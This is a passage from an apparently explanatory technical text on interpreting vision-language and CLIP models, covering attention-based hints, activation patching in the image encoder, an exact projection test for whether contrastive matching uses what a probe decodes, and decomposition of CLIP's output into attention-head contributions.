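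LLaVA-NeXT 7B gained the most, 11.1 points. But for technical reasons the LLaVA and InternVL models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so their gains show that a hint from another model helps. The two Qwen and two Gemma models used their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Their attention therefore contained useful information about where to look that they had not fully used in their first answers.

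Darkening the picture changes the image encoder's output, so the second answer may be better because the encoder produced clearer vectors. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the answer was decodable from the original vectors. Attention to a line of text doesn't show this either, because a model can attend to the words and still misread them.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, intervened inside the image encoder itself. They added noise to a picture, restored one state from the clean picture, and measured how much of CLIP's original image-text similarity came back:

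$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{restored}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

They compared $\Gamma$ for each patch with how much the patch overlapped the object described in the text. The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples, and it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09 in larger models. They conclude that the most influential states are often not at the object.

Their measure of overlap makes this hard to judge. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of an influential state in the wrong place has $\Gamma=0.718$ and an overlap of 0.049, about what a patch inside such a box would score. Other influential patches had no overlap at all, so the conclusion may still be right. The experiment tests where influential states are, not whether a probe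 could read the answer from them.

### An exact test for contrastive models

In a contrastive model, the last step from vector to answer is simple enough to replace some of these experiments with a calculation. As before, matching prefers the first of two captions if $d\cdot z>0$, where $d=w_1-w_2$ is the difference between their text vectors and $z$ is the image vector. Suppose a probe reads the direction $p$, of length 1. Removing that direction from $z$ changes $d\cdot z$ by

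$$-(p\cdot z)(d\cdot p)$$

and replacing only that component with the one from another picture, $z^{*}$, changes it by

$$(p\cdot z^{*}-p\cdot z)(d\cdot p)$$

If $d\cdot p=0$, neither intervention can affect the answer for any picture, even if the image vector is rescaled afterwards.

In the earlier example with one and two cats, the probe reads the second number, so $p=(0,1,0)$. The original captions give $d=(0,0,0.40)$, so $d\cdot p=0$. It follows from the vectors alone that the count is decodable but matching cannot use it. With the better captions, $d=(0,-0.40,0)$, so changing the second number from −0.20 to 0.20 moves the score difference from 0.08 to −0.08 and changes the answer from one cat to two.

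With more captions, a researcher can compute the part of the image vector that matching uses. Zeng puts the text vectors in the columns of a matrix $E$ and projects onto their span with

$$P_S=E(E^{\top}E)^{+}E^{\top}$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The share of the probe's direction inside the span is $\lVert P_S\,p\rVert^2$. For four captions in a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction would have an average share of about 4/768, or 0.5%. A share that low would suggest that matching hardly responds to what the probe reads. However, several directions may carry the count, and the probe need not have found the one that matching uses. It is safer to train a second probe on $P_S z$. If that probe cannot recover the count but a probe on $z$ can, matching has no linear access to the count with those captions.

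The calculation covers only the last step, but a probe on averaged patch vectors, like the one Chandhok and colleagues used for CLIP's counting score, reads the encoder before pooling and projection. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) traces what happens in between by writing CLIP's projected image vector as a sum of contributions from its layers. Each attention layer's contribution splits into parts from its attention heads, which are units that each collect information in their own way. Because the similarity score is a dot product, it splits into the same parts.

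Gandelsman and colleagues replaced parts of CLIP's image encoder with their averages over many pictures and found that the last four attention layers make most of the direct contribution to its output. Earlier layers affect the output mainly through later ones. The researchers also removed the attention heads associated with background and tested CLIP on photos of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the species. Accuracy on the hardest group of photos rose from 48% to 73%, so CLIP had been using the background to identify the birds.

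They also found a head in a late layer whose output best matched descriptions such as "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people". Replacing this head's contribution with its average would directly test the counting gap. If a probe's accuracy on the projected vector falls and matching accuracy does not, the head supplies count information that image-text matching does not use.
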